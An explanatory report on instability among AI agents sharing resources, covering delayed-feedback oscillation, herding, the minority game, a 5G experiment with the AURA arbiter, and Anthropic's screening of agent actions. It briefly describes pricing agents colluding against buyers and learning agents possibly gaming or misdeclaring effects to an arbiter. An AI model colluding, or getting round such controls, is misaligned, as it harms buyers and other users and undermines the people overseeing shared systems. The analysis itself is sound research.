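# Coordination and stability among AI agents that share resources

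## Shared resources, agents and what instability means

The study of coordination among AI agents concerns programs that pursue goals on their own while sharing computers, networks, files or markets. Each program can do its own job correctly while the group works badly. Researchers have studied this problem for decades, mostly in people, firms and simple software. Companies now run hundreds or thousands of language-model agents side by side and have begun to encounter this problem in practice.

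Wilson Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, a January 2026 post from the coding-software company Cursor, describes one such case, in which his team put many agents to work on a single software project. The agents had equal status and coordinated through a shared file, where each agent checked what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status. A lock on the file, which only one agent could hold at a time, was meant to stop two agents from claiming the same task. Some agents held the lock too long or failed to release it. Even when the locking worked as intended, twenty agents completed only about as much work as two or three, and spent most of their time waiting.

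That kind of waiting can happen without a faulty agent. Help Net Security's *When AI agents interact, risk can emerge without warning* reports on a study from the Fraunhofer Institute for Open Communication Systems in which the researchers attribute the risk to the system's structure. They argue that feedback loops and shared signals can disturb a whole power grid while each agent on it stays within its defined parameters. They reason from diagrams, earlier literature and two worked-out scenarios, so the study is better evidence of how such a failure could happen than of how often one does.

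### Agents, resources and capacity

Authors define "agent" differently. This report uses the word for a program that repeatedly observes, decides and acts towards a goal without a person approving each step. The definition doesn't imply will or consciousness. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) uses "autonomy" in the same narrow sense, to mean automation without a human in the loop. Saying that an agent wants something is shorthand for saying that its owner or training gave it that goal.

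A resource is shared when one agent's use of it changes what is left for the others. For language-model agents, the most immediate example is access to the model itself, because providers limit how many requests and tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) a customer may send per minute. *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) lists charging slots for electric vehicles, relay bandwidth for drones and priority at a road junction as physical examples. A market is also a shared resource, because an agent that takes the cheapest offer leaves a more expensive one for the next buyer.

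Capacity is the most demand a resource can serve in a given period, and overload is demand above capacity. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) uses a simple model in which N agents decide independently, in each round, whether to ask for one unit of a resource with capacity C. If the number that ask, A, is at most C, every agent that asked gets its unit. If A is greater than C, the resource is in overload and asking brings a penalty. Both extremes are a problem, since the resource is swamped when all N agents ask and idle when none do.

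An agent deciding whether to ask for a shared resource will normally weigh its own prospects, but it has no reason to weigh the harm its request does to others. Economists call such a harm an externality. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, gives the example of an AI assistant that could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, let its user choose later and cancel the rest. The user gains a little convenience, but other diners find the town fully booked. If their assistants do the same, restaurants can turn people away in the afternoon and then be half empty at night.

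### Equilibrium, and why agents may never reach it

An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no agent can gain by changing only its own choice. Predictions of what self-interested parties will do usually start with equilibrium, but a small case of the request model shows what it leaves out.

In a simple example, five agents share a resource with a capacity of three. A successful request earns an agent 1, a request during overload earns −1, and staying out earns 0. If exactly three agents make requests, none of them gains by withdrawing, since its payoff would fall from 1 to 0. Neither of the other two gains by joining, since a fourth request would overload the resource and earn −1. Three requests are therefore an equilibrium, and a good one. But there are ten ways to choose three agents out of five, so there are ten equilibria of this kind, and the agents can't tell from the set-up which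 one to play.

Suppose all five agents follow the same sensible-looking rule of asking if there was room in the last round and staying out if there was overload. In the first round all five ask, and the resource overloads. In the second nobody asks, which leaves room, so in the third all five ask again. Demand alternates between 5 and 0 for as long as the agents follow the rule. Average demand is 2.5, which is below capacity, but the agents never reach any of the ten equilibria.

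Randomising breaks up the alternation but helps less than one might hope. The five agents also have an equilibrium in which each asks with the same probability p. For an agent to be indifferent between asking and staying out, its request must be as likely to fail as to succeed, so the chance that at least three of the other four ask must be one half. That condition is 4p³ − 3p⁴ = ½, which gives p of about 0.61. Overload then occurs in roughly 36% of rounds, and each agent's average gain is zero, the same as if it never asked.

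Hammond and colleagues describe instability in terms of dynamical systems, which are sets of equations for how quantities change over time. When agents follow fixed strategies, only their actions and the state of the environment change. When agents learn, their strategies also change, at a pace that depends on settings such as the learning rate. An equilibrium is a fixed point of the system, a state that does not change once reached. The system may instead cycle forever or behave chaotically, meaning that a tiny difference at the start leads to a very different course. Q-learning is a standard method by which a program learns the value of its actions through trial and error. Under modest conditions, it settles on the best policy when one agent uses it alone, but it can cycle forever when several agents with partly opposed interests use it together.

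It is unclear how far this applies to current systems. In some theoretical settings, chaos becomes typical as the number of learning agents grows. But most of the results concern small abstract games and simple learning rules, and Hammond and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no chaotic dynamics in frontier AI systems. The 5, 0, 5, 0 example requires no learning, which is some reason to expect simpler problems, such as oscillation, to appear before chaos.

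### Oscillation, overload and runaway

"Instability" covers at least three patterns that an operator would see in the record of a shared resource.

In an oscillation, use of a resource repeatedly rises above and falls below the level that would suit everyone. For example, navigation agents may all leave a crowded road for an empty one, crowd that road, and then turn back. Average use can look healthy throughout these swings.

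Overload occurs when demand exceeds capacity, even in a single burst. *HiveMind* (2026), a paper on scheduling for language-model agents, records a case from 15 April 2026 in which eleven agents shared one access key to Anthropic's models through a single network proxy. Three failed with connection errors, wasting about 135,000 tokens. The other eight finished because they happened to spread out their requests. *HiveMind* estimates that starting the agents five seconds apart would have let all eleven finish. That estimate concerns only one run, but it is consistent with a resource that had enough capacity for the whole job but not for so many requests at once.

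In a runaway fall or depletion, each change causes further change in the same direction. Automated sellers sell because the price has dropped, and each sale lowers it further. Fishing fleets empty a lake in the same way when each takes more because the others are taking more. Engineers call this a feedback loop, meaning that a system's output returns as its input. Some feedback loops dampen a disturbance, but the ones that produce a runaway amplify it.

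The patterns can occur together (the five agents with the simple rule oscillate into overload every second round), but they need different remedies. Extra capacity is the obvious remedy for overload, but it may do nothing for an oscillation. In the example, demand still runs 5, 0, 5, 0 if capacity rises from three to four. A depleted stock may not recover when demand falls, so a late remedy helps much less there than on a busy network.

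In all of these cases, faster agents leave people less time to step in. Hammond and colleagues point out that competition favours automated traders that act much faster than their human overseers.

### Failing to fit together, and wanting different things

Suppose an operator finds the five agents in overload. Whether they have a coordination problem or a conflict of interest depends on whose agents they are and what goals they have, and the record of requests does not contain this information.

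If one company owns all five agents and cares only about the total number of units served, the ten good equilibria are equally good. The agents can still fail to coordinate their actions, which Hammond and colleagues call miscoordination. They reserve the word for agents with identical preferences over outcomes, so it doesn't cover two agents that each want to win the same prize. In their simplest example, driving is safe if everyone keeps left or everyone keeps right, but a mixture is lethal. It is often unclear whose action caused a result, which limits how much agents can learn from experience. For example, an agent that made a request during an overload cannot tell whether its own request was the extra one.

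If five rival companies own the agents, each would like its agent to be among the three that get served. All five still prefer orderly use by three agents to chaotic use by five, so their interests overlap, but they disagree over who should stand aside. Hammond and colleagues use "conflict" for any outcome in such a mixed setting that could be changed to make at least one party better off without making another worse off. This definition covers wars and lawsuits as well as the gradual depletion of a common fishery. When owners' interests diverge, loyal agents don't prevent conflict, because each agent presses its own owner's claim.

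Collusion, the remaining failure in the taxonomy, is cooperation among agents when people outside the group need them to compete. For example, sellers' pricing programs can learn to keep prices high together, at the buyers' expense. This rarely arises on a network link or in a codebase, where everybody wants the agents to cooperate. In markets, if agents have a channel they could use to avoid destabilising one another, they could also use it to fix prices.

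The division affects how much to expect from better AI. Hammond and colleagues think it reasonable to expect miscoordination to mostly recede as agents get better at communicating and at reasoning about each other. They don't expect the same of conflict and collusion, where the incentives themselves are at fault and agents that follow them more skilfully can make the outcome worse. The benefit of more capable agents therefore depends on how many real cases are of each kind. The examples so far are closer to miscoordination, since Cursor's agents all served a single project and the eleven agents in *HiveMind* ran on one customer's key.

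### The scale in 2026

In early 2025, Hammond and colleagues still described groups of advanced agents as relatively rare, but that description is already outdated. After abandoning the shared file, Lin's team ran hundreds of agents at once for nearly a week, trying to build a web browser from scratch. The agents wrote more than a million lines of code across a thousand files. Fortune (2026) noted that the project was buggy and incomplete, and that such runs are expensive.

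The numbers are larger inside an AI developer. In August 2026, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any given moment on research and engineering tasks on its main in-house platform, according to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Soni, Reuters, 17 September). The company screens every action before the agent carries it out. That month it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or more than 21,000 actions. These are the company's own figures, and they don't show how many of the 30,000 agents competed for the same files or machines at the same time.

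### Three questions

For groups of this size, the first question is how agents that are each working properly come to destabilise one another. The possible causes so far are that agents react to out-of-date information, all make the same choice, or amplify each other's reactions.

Agents may coordinate better if they publish their plans, letting others see what they intend to do before they act. In theory, this should help agents with identical preferences. One agent can announce its choice and the rest can adapt to it, since the announcer has no reason to lie and the others have no reason to ignore it. Cursor's experience is consistent with this. Lin's team replaced the shared file with planner agents that create tasks and worker agents that carry them out, after which Lin reported hundreds of workers sending changes to the same branch of the code "with minimal conflicts". But the team changed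 the hierarchy, the division of labour and the prompts over the same period, so the improvement cannot be credited to planning alone. Between rivals, an announcement can be strategic, so the agent receiving it has to consider why the other made it.

An agent is opaque when others cannot tell its goals, reasoning or future behaviour from what they can observe. Hammond and colleagues treat the wider problem as information asymmetry, in which the parties to a joint action hold different information relevant to it. This may happen because there is too much to convey or too little time to convey it, or because the agent that holds the information benefits from withholding it, like the seller of a used car who knows its faults. Faster communication helps in the first case but does little when an agent has a motive for secrecy. The operator looking at five agents in overload faces the same difficulty,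 because their requests look identical whether they have only failed to coordinate or are rivals. A shared timetable would be enough if they had only failed to coordinate, but rivals would also need a reason to keep to it.

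## Oscillation when agents act on old information

Agents that follow a sensible rule for correcting an imbalance can still make it worse if their information about the shared resource is out of date. For example, suppose several agents manage a computing cluster that works best with 100 jobs, adding jobs when the load is below 100 and removing them when it is above. If the load figure they see is ten minutes old, they keep removing jobs for ten minutes after the load falls to 100. Once the figure shows that the load is too low, they add jobs and overshoot in the other direction.

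### How much correction a delay allows

One equation is enough to reproduce this:

x(t+1) = x(t) − k(x(t−d) − x*)

Here x(t) is the load at step t and x* is the target. The agents act on a load measurement that is d steps old. The gain, k, is the share of the observed error that the agents together remove in one step. Whether the load settles depends only on k and d.

To see why, write e for the error, x − x*, so that e(t+1) = e(t) − k·e(t−d). Then look for solutions in which each step multiplies the error by the same number z. Substituting e(t) = z^t gives

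z^d · (1 − z) = k

A complex z corresponds to an error that swings from one side of the target to the other. The error dies away if every solution z has a size below 1, as all of them do when the gain is very small. The limit is the gain at which some solution first reaches size 1. At that size z only turns the swing through an angle ω at each step, and the size of 1 − z is 2 sin(ω/2), which must equal k. The left side must also be a positive real number, and the smallest gain that allows this has ω = π/(2d+1). The load therefore settles if k is above zero and

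k < 2 sin(π / (2(2d+1)))

Matsunaga (1999), in *The asymptotic stability of xₙ₊₁ − xₙ + Axₙ₋ₖ = 0*, proves a more general version of this result and credits the original to Levin and May (1976) and Kuruklis (1994). The same equation appears in neural network training, where some methods save time by computing corrections from old values. In a simulation from *PipeMare* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), a gain of 0.2 led to rapid divergence at a delay of ten steps, for which the stability limit on the gain is 0.15.

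| Age of the information (d, in steps) | Gain must be below | Length of one full swing at the limit | Most agents, at 8% each, that still settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 steps | 24 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 steps | 12 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 10 steps | 7 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 14 steps | 5 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 42 steps | 1 |

When agents respond to the same figure, their corrections add up, which explains the last column. Ten agents that each remove 8% of the error have a combined gain of 0.8, which is below the limit for d = 1 and above it for d = 2. Suppose ten extra jobs arrive at a cluster that was on target. With d = 1, the load swings from 10 above target to 7.6 below, then 5.5 above, then 3.8 below, and eventually settles. With d = 2, it swings from 10 above to 15.6 below, then 21.5 above, then 32 below. A real load can't fall below zero or rise forever, so the swings eventually stop growing, but they continue.

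An owner who tests one of these agents alone will find nothing wrong with it, because a single agent with d = 2 brings the load back to target without overshooting. The share of the gap that each agent can safely correct depends on how many others are also correcting it (about 6% each for ten agents, 0.6% each for a hundred), and an agent often has no way to count them.

Making agents act more often can cause the same problem. If the load figures are always ten minutes old, agents that act every ten minutes have d = 1, and twelve of them can correct 8% each. If their owners make them act every minute, the same figures are ten steps old, and even two agents making corrections of that size are too many. The owners could avoid this by making each correction smaller, which is roughly how internet congestion control treats increases in sending rate.

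A high gain can cause oscillation even without a delay. The five agents that alternated between 5 requests and 0 were reacting to the latest round. But an excess of two requests made all five withdraw, a correction 2.5 times the size of the error. *Memory loss can prevent chaos in games dynamics* describes something similar in a game where learning players choose between two congestible resources. If the players remember everything, a high enough learning rate makes chaos inevitable under mild conditions. If they discount old experience heavily enough, their behavior alternates regularly between two states instead, which is still an oscillation but is easier to predict.

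### Computational ecosystems

Real agents rarely correct errors in strict proportion or all at the same moment. In 1988 Bernardo Huberman and Tad Hogg published a looser model of what they called computational ecologies, in which many programs choose among resources using imperfect and delayed information. According to *Learning in Multi-level Stochastic games with Delayed Information* (2013), a 1989 follow-up by Jeffrey Kephart, Hogg and Huberman showed that simulated agents behave as the model's equation predicts.

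Youssefmir and Huberman, in *Clustered Volatility in Multiagent Dynamics*, set out a version with two resources. Each resource's payoff depends on the fraction of agents using it. Each agent reconsiders its choice at random moments, at an average rate α, and picks whichever resource seems to pay more. It sees the payoffs with a random error of typical size σ. If f is the fraction of agents on the first resource and ρ is the chance that an agent reconsidering now would choose it, then

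df/dt = −α(f − ρ)

With no delay and no error, the population settles where both resources are equally good. When information is delayed, ρ depends on where the agents were some time ago, so they move to the resource that used to be better. The population then oscillates, sometimes chaotically.

Errors in the agents' knowledge move the resting point away from the best split and towards half and half. In the main worked example, equal payoffs require 75% of the agents on the first resource, and errors of the assumed size shift the resting point to about 70%. But errors also make oscillation less likely by lowering the gain, so more precise agents need fresher data. A small difference in payoffs moves nearly all the agents to the same resource when they judge payoffs precisely, but only a few when they judge badly. In the same example σ is small, and by the model's stability condition a delay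 of about 0.6 of the average time between an agent's decisions is enough to start an oscillation.

Hogg and Huberman proposed a remedy in *Controlling chaos in distributed systems* (1991). They let agents switch between strategies, so that strategies that earn more gain agents from the rest. Youssefmir and Huberman work through a case in which a strategy is the age of the information an agent uses. There are 100 strategies, with delays from 5 to 45 time units, and 99% of the agents begin with a delay of 5. The population swings chaotically for a while and then settles.

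This result is surprising because nearly every available alternative uses older information than the agents started with. The approach works because agents with data of different ages respond to the same swing at different times, so their corrections partly cancel. A fleet of identical agents reading the same monitor lacks this variety.

Youssefmir and Huberman simulated 5,000 individual agents instead of solving the equations for an infinite population, and found that the system settled but bursts of instability kept interrupting it. Once the resource is in balance, all the strategies earn the same, so the mix of strategies drifts at random until it can no longer keep the resource stable. During the burst that follows, some strategies earn more than others again, and the difference in rewards pushes the mix back to a stable one. Slower switching between strategies made the bursts rarer but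 longer. Larger populations helped less than they would have if the bursts were ordinary random noise.

The remedy also requires agents that are free to change strategy. *Efficiency through disinformation* (Metzler, Klein and Bar-Yam) assumes that nobody can change the agents. Clients send requests to whichever of two servers seems to have the shorter wait, and old load figures make the load swing between the two. The servers can respond by reporting false load figures or by refusing some clients. *Handling emergent resource use oscillations* (Klein, Metzler and Bar-Yam, 2005) develops selective misinformation for networks in which nobody is in charge. Refusing clients works whatever they believe, but false figures work only while clients keep believing them, which seems unlikely if the clients can check.

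### Two agents on one 5G network

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) tried refusal on a mobile network in *Taming the Agentic RAN*. The RAN, or radio access network, connects phones to base stations. O-RAN is a set of open standards that lets control programs from different vendors run on the same base station. The programs have no standard way to learn each other's goals, so one vendor's agent may not know that another's exists.

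The experiment ran real 5G software on a single server with a simulated radio link. The base station had 51 resource blocks, the units of radio capacity it allocates. It served two slices, virtual networks with separate service guarantees, each with one device. Slice 1 started with a quota of 22 blocks and slice 2 with 18. A shared cap on the total, initially 48 blocks, represented an energy-saving mode. If the quotas added up to more than the cap, the base station scaled both down.

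One agent protected service quality. Every five seconds, it added two blocks to slice 1's quota if messages in that slice took longer than 18 milliseconds, and two blocks to slice 2's quota if throughput in that slice fell below 8 Mbit/s. The other agent saved energy. It lowered the cap by two blocks when the slices used less than 72% of it, and raised it by two when they used more than 92%.

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang expected the agents to work against each other. The latency agent would raise its quota to gain headroom, and the energy agent would treat the headroom as waste and cut the cap. The lower cap would slow slice 1, and the latency agent would request more. The researchers put the loop delay at about 7 seconds, rounded up. Most of it was the five-second interval between the agents' actions. Sampling added an estimated second, and the base station took a measured 0.27 seconds to apply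 a change.

The experiment compared four arrangements, with five runs of each. Each run lasted six minutes and included two periods of heavier traffic on slice 1. The table gives averages, with swings in resource blocks after the first 40 seconds and missed targets as a share of measurement periods.

| Arrangement | Swing in the cap | Swing in slice 1's quota | Slice 1 too slow | Slice 2 short of throughput |
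|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0 | 0 | 82.8% | 0.6% |
| Latency agent alone | 0 | 19.0 | 81.7% | 55.0% |
| Both agents | 8.4 | 10.4 | 84.5% | 40.2% |
| Both agents with an arbiter | 0.4 | 1.4 | 92.9% | 0.3% |

### What the arbiter checks

The arbiter, AURA, is a small program between the agents and the base station. Agents send it proposed changes and declare how each would affect the quotas or the cap. AURA works without information about how an agent reached its decision. It passes on only proposals that meet three conditions.

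The feasibility check requires that the quotas add up to no more than the cap, that the cap not exceed the total of 51 blocks, and that slice 1 keep a guaranteed minimum. It therefore rejects an energy agent's request to cut the cap below the sum of the current quotas.

The waiting time blocks any change to a quantity for 8 seconds after the previous change. Because this is longer than the estimated loop delay, the effect of each change should be visible before the next one. In the equation, this reduces d to 0. It also stops the agents' corrections from adding up, since only one gets through at a time. However, the wait slows the response. If agents that each correct 8% have to take turns, halving an error takes nine changes and more than a minute.

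The minimum step of one block prevents changes too small to matter. When proposals conflict, the arbiter prioritises restoring guaranteed service, then throughput, then energy saving. When it refuses a request, it reports which condition the agent failed, so that the agent can look again before repeating the request.

### How far the results support the theory

The cap's swing fell from 8.4 blocks to 0.4, but this is weak evidence that the waiting time fixed a delay problem. Across the five arbitrated runs, AURA refused 548 proposals: 537 for feasibility, 11 for the waiting time and none for the minimum step, since the agents always moved by two blocks. Refusal counts can understate the waiting time's effect, because the feasibility check stops most changes and leaves few for the waiting time to block. A run with only the feasibility check would have separated the two effects, but Hashemi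 Natanzi and Tang don't report one.

It is also unclear whether the agents' interaction caused the swing. The main comparison is between the latency agent alone, when the cap stayed still, and both agents together, when it moved. But only the energy agent can move the cap, so the cap could not have moved without it. The comparison lacks a run with the energy agent alone. In calibration tests, 13 blocks carried 17 Mbit/s, so the opening traffic of 30 Mbit/s would need roughly half of the 48-block cap, well under the 72% threshold. The energy agent would therefore probably have started cutting the cap on its first turn, even without the latency agent.

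The latency agent alone was evidently enough to starve slice 2, which was short of throughput 55% of the time with only that agent running and 40% of the time with both agents. Adding the energy agent, if anything, eased the shortage, so this isn't an interaction effect either.

The latency figures are another reason to doubt the supposed conflict between the agents. Slice 1 missed its target more than 80% of the time even with no agents, which Hashemi Natanzi and Tang attribute to noise in the simulated radio. The latency agent therefore had a reason to ask for more blocks almost constantly, whatever the energy agent did. When it worked alone, it moved the quota a lot, but the share of slow periods hardly changed (81.7% against 82.8%). This coarse measure shows little sign that extra blocks made slice 1 faster, and the supposed conflict depends on their having that effect.

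Hashemi Natanzi and Tang also sketch a proof that the two agents must oscillate. The system has a balance point at which slice 1 just meets its target and the slices use just enough of the cap. If the agents' combined response is strong enough, the balance point is unstable. The limits on the quota and the cap leave only finitely many possible states, so the system must eventually return to an earlier state, and they conclude that it must enter a cycle.

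The last step doesn't follow, because the system could instead come to rest with, for example, the quota at its highest and the cap at its lowest. The paper's own model makes this quite likely, since a tighter cap leads to a larger quota, which leads to a still tighter cap, until both reach their limits. Oscillation is more likely when the responses have opposite signs. Matsunaga's proof covers an extreme case in which each of two quantities responds only to the other, one rising and the other falling, and they never settle however small the gain. The 5G agents could still cycle from some starting points if both moved at once, so the sketch is incomplete rather than refuted. The paper leaves the full argument to an extended version.

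The measurements look more like settling than cycling. With these settings, the proof sketch implies a cycle of at least 4 blocks. During the second period of heavy traffic and its aftermath, the cap moved by 0, 2, 0, 2 and 6 blocks in the five runs. Only one run reached the predicted minimum, and a movement of 2 is a single step by the energy agent. The cap's average movement was 18.8 blocks over the whole run, 8.4 without the first 40 seconds, and 2.0 in that later window. Varying the delay and the step size would have tested the theory directly, but Hashemi Natanzi and Tang leave that to future work.

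Both agents followed simple fixed rules, chosen so that nobody could blame the result on a peculiar AI model. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how learning or language-model agents would behave. Such agents might notice the pattern and adapt, or find ways to get more proposals through. The experiment also covered only one simulated cell, with five runs per arrangement, which is a small basis for a general claim.

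The better-supported finding is that an arbiter can hold a shared quantity steady and protect a bystander without knowing what the agents want. In these runs, it did so largely by stopping the agents from changing the settings. The system settled at about 26 blocks for slice 1, 18 for slice 2 and a cap of 44. Because the quotas added up to exactly the cap, the energy agent couldn't lower the cap and the latency agent couldn't raise a quota. Slice 1 missed its target 92.9% of the time, the worst result of the four arrangements. When Hashemi Natanzi and Tang fixed the same settings with no agents running, slice 1 missed its target 87.0% of the time, and they could not fully explain the difference.

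They propose letting an agent request a larger quota and a higher cap together, which would let the latency agent escape the deadlock. The energy agent would then lose some of its savings, so somebody still has to decide whose goal comes first. AURA also accepts each agent's declared effect without checking it. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang suggest comparing declarations with what happens and quarantining agents whose declarations are wrong, but the experiment did not include this.

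## Overload when agents make the same choice

Agents can overload a resource even when their information is up to date. The five agents that alternated between 5 requests and 0 did so because they all saw the same result and followed the same rule. Making the same choice at the same time in this way is called herding.

### A forecast that defeats itself

The standard illustration is El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. In *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, Arthur (1994) imagines 100 people who each decide every week whether to go there. The evening is enjoyable only if fewer than 60 turn up. Each person knows only how many came in past weeks and can't ask what the others will do.

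Suppose everyone trusts the same forecast. If it predicts a quiet night, all 100 people go and the bar is packed. If it predicts a crowd, everyone stays home and the bar is empty. The forecast is wrong either way because everyone acts on it, so better data or a better method won't fix this.

Arthur then simulated people who forecast differently. He wrote several dozen rules, such as "attendance will match last week's" or "attendance will match the average of the last four weeks". He gave each person a random handful and had them follow whichever of their rules had lately been most accurate. Average attendance settled at 60. People kept switching rules, but the average stayed there because when many people forecast high attendance, they stay away, which favours the rules that predict low attendance.

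The result depends on people holding different prediction rules. Arthur points out that if every rule predicted attendance below 60, all 100 people would always go. He leaves the reader to consider what would happen if everyone held the same set of rules. In his set-up, they would all follow whichever rule had been most accurate, so attendance would be 0 or 100 every week.

*Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game* (Challet and Zhang, 1997) simplified the El Farol bar problem into what is now called the minority game. An odd number of players each pick one of two sides, and the players on the less popular side win. They know only which side won in each of the last M rounds. A strategy is a table that gives a choice for each of the 2^M possible histories. Each player starts with a few random strategies and, in each round, uses the one that would have scored best so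 far. With 1,001 players, at most 500 can win a round, and a more uneven split produces fewer winners, so the size of the swings in how many players pick each side measures the waste.

Challet and Zhang also tried periodically replacing the worst player with a copy of the best. The swings shrank when they gave some copies a new strategy, but when all the copies were exact, clones of one player filled the population and there was "tremendous waste".

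Later work found that the swings depend on the ratio of 2^M to the number of players. When the ratio is small, there are too few distinct strategies for the number of players, which causes herding, according to *Minority Games With Applications to Distributed Decision Making and Control* (2016). The players then do worse than if they had chosen at random, as the review *Minority Games* (2008) explains. When the ratio is very large, they do about as well as they would by choosing at random. They do better than that only at ratios in between, and an introductory guide, *The Minority Game*, puts the best ratio at about one half. For 1,001 players, that means remembering about nine rounds.

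### Seven agents and two units

A small case shows what herding does to a resource. Seven agents share a capacity of 2, and each asks for a unit with probability 2/7, so that average demand equals capacity. If they decide independently, the chance of overload is

P(A > 2) = 1 − (5/7)⁷ − 7(2/7)(5/7)⁶ − 21(2/7)²(5/7)⁵ ≈ 0.32

where A is the number that ask. Now suppose that the seven reason identically from the same data, so that they all ask (with probability 2/7) or all stay out. Seen singly, each agent behaves as before, and average demand is still 2. The table compares these cases with two alternatives, on the assumption that an overloaded resource still serves two agents.

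| How the seven agents decide | Rounds in overload | Average excess demand | Average units served |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently, probability 2/7 | 32% | 0.46 | 1.54 |
| As one block, probability 2/7 | 29% | 1.43 | 0.57 |
| Independently, probability 1/7 | 7% | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Taking turns, two per round | 0% | 0 | 2 |

The block overloads the resource less often than independent agents at the same rate, but it does so by five units each time and leaves the resource idle in the other 71% of rounds. If nobody gets served during an overload, the independent agents still obtain 0.90 units per round, while the block never obtains any. An operator who counted only how often overload occurs would nonetheless prefer the block.

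Partial herding lies between these extremes. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, by Dhwanil Mori and Neil Johnson, gives the variance of demand when each pair of agents has correlation ρ:

Var(A) = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

For the seven agents, variance rises from 1.43 when ρ is 0 to 10 when ρ is 1. Larger groups are far more sensitive to correlation. Among 700 agents, a correlation of 0.01, too small to notice by watching two of them, multiplies the variance by eight. Mori and Johnson infer that correlation makes overload more likely, but in the block of seven, herding makes overload slightly rarer and much larger.

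### Do more sophisticated agents do better?

Johnson's *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, from March 2026, tests this with seven agents and capacities from 1 to 6. Each agent contains a small, old language model (124 to 410 million parameters) that reads a list of recent demand figures and predicts the next. Outside code turns the prediction into r, the probability that there will be room. The agent also has a disposition d between 0 and 1, which determines how far it follows the prediction or does the opposite. It then asks with probability

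d·r + (1 − d)(1 − r)

Johnson compares five populations, which he ranks by sophistication:

1. agents that flip independent coins
2. identical models that learn by adjusting their dispositions
3. different models that don't learn
4. different models that learn
5. different models that learn and also sort themselves into groups with similar dispositions

He calculated the results for the coin-flippers and the identical learners, and simulated the others in 20 runs of 500 rounds at each capacity.

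At capacities of 3 or less, the coin-flippers overloaded the resource least and the identical learners overloaded it most. At capacities of 4 or more, the mixed populations that learn did best, and overload almost vanished at the highest capacities. The switch happened where capacity was about half the number of agents, and this held with 11 and 15 agents. Johnson concludes that the ratio of capacity to agents, which an operator can know in advance, determines whether sophistication helps. Grouping reduced overload when the resource was scarce, because groups of three, three and one rarely all try to use it at once. But at capacity 1, the grouped agents still overloaded it in 91.5% of rounds.

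The comparison favours the coin-flippers, because Johnson built them to ask at the right rate, capacity divided by population. At capacity 1, this rate causes overload in 26% of rounds. The other agents had to find a suitable rate themselves, and the design made this hard. Their dispositions start evenly spread from 0 to 1, so those that follow the forecast and those that oppose it cancel out. If the models agree on r, half the agents ask on average under the formula, whatever r is.

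Seven agents tossing fair coins would overload a capacity of 1 in 94% of rounds, so tribes are hardly needed to explain the 91.5%. The crossover would also appear if about half the agents always asked, because their demand would exceed small capacities and fit within large ones. Some of the success at high capacity comes from leaving capacity unused. Johnson notes that demand from the grouped agents stays at around 3 or 4 when there is room for more. At capacity 5, the coin-flippers overload the resource in 36% of rounds but obtain 4.5 units on average.

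Johnson also reports that some agents "profit" from collective failure. An agent wins a round either by obtaining a unit or by staying out during overload. At capacity 1, grouped agents that follow their forecasts won 84.2% of the time. Only 8.5% of rounds were free of overload, so at least nine in ten of those wins came from staying out, and these agents got almost nothing from the resource.

Johnson added a mechanism that moves agents towards others with similar dispositions, so the groups themselves are not evidence that language models form tribes. He leaves open whether groups would form without the mechanism.

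### The test with commercial models

In February 2026 Mori and Johnson published a companion test with larger models, which could read instructions and explain their choices. One set was GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the other was smaller models from the same three companies. All are now out of date. The agents knew the capacity and the number of players, saw the last five to ten rounds of attendance and couldn't communicate. With four agents and a capacity of 2, the large models overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds and the small ones in 53.8%. If each agent had flipped a coin independently, they would have overloaded it in 31.25% of rounds.

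The coin-flippers are a demanding benchmark, because the instructions told the models to win as often as possible, and staying out during overload again counted as winning. Those payoffs have an equilibrium in which every agent asks with the same probability, about 0.65 (the solution of p³ − 3p² + 1 = 0), and overload occurs in 57% of rounds. The small models therefore did about as well as expected of self-interested agents, and only the large ones did clearly worse.

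Even the gap between large and small models is doubtful. Mori and Johnson warn that their 43 runs also differed in the agents' personality prompts and in the amount of added randomness. Another of their results is hard to reconcile with the 72.5% overload rate. They sorted agents by behaviour and placed 19 of the 20 from the large-model, four-agent runs in a category whose members asked during overload in an average of only 21% of rounds. But when four agents overload a capacity of 2, at least three of them must be asking. At 72.5% overload, the average agent should therefore have asked during overload in at least 54% of rounds.

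Personality prompts made a bigger difference than model size. In groups of three large models with a capacity of 1, overload occurred in 25% of rounds when the prompt told all three to be cautious, 70% when it told them to be contrarian, 81% when it told them to expect trends to continue, and 89% when it told them to be optimistic. The timing of their requests was almost uncorrelated, but the optimists asked in nearly every round. The block of seven, by contrast, asks at the right average rate but all at once.

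### Copies of one model

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives evidence that current models make similar choices. In an early version of one experiment, 30 agents running on the same model started at the same time to build a game, and 18 of them created a branch (a separate working copy of the code) named "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked a group to make something impressive, more than half the agents built either a ray tracer (a program that renders images by following light) or a compiler that can compile itself. These agents could talk to each other and still ran into similar failures.

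Clashing branch names are easy to fix, but it is more serious when agents all choose the same server or start jobs at the same time. In another of Anthropic's tests, agents flooded a shared job queue. Anthropic picked these examples and had no human group for comparison, so they don't show how much more alike the agents are than people would be. The company expects more variety outside the laboratory, where agents have different histories and run on different models, but it still expects agents in the same situation to behave much more alike than humans would.

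### A race for compute

Agents can also make the same choice because it benefits each of them. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), five agents shared a server with 20 units of computing power per round. Each could request 2 to 8 units. If requests exceeded 20 in total, the server multiplied each one by (20/total)², so a small excess considerably reduced what everyone received.

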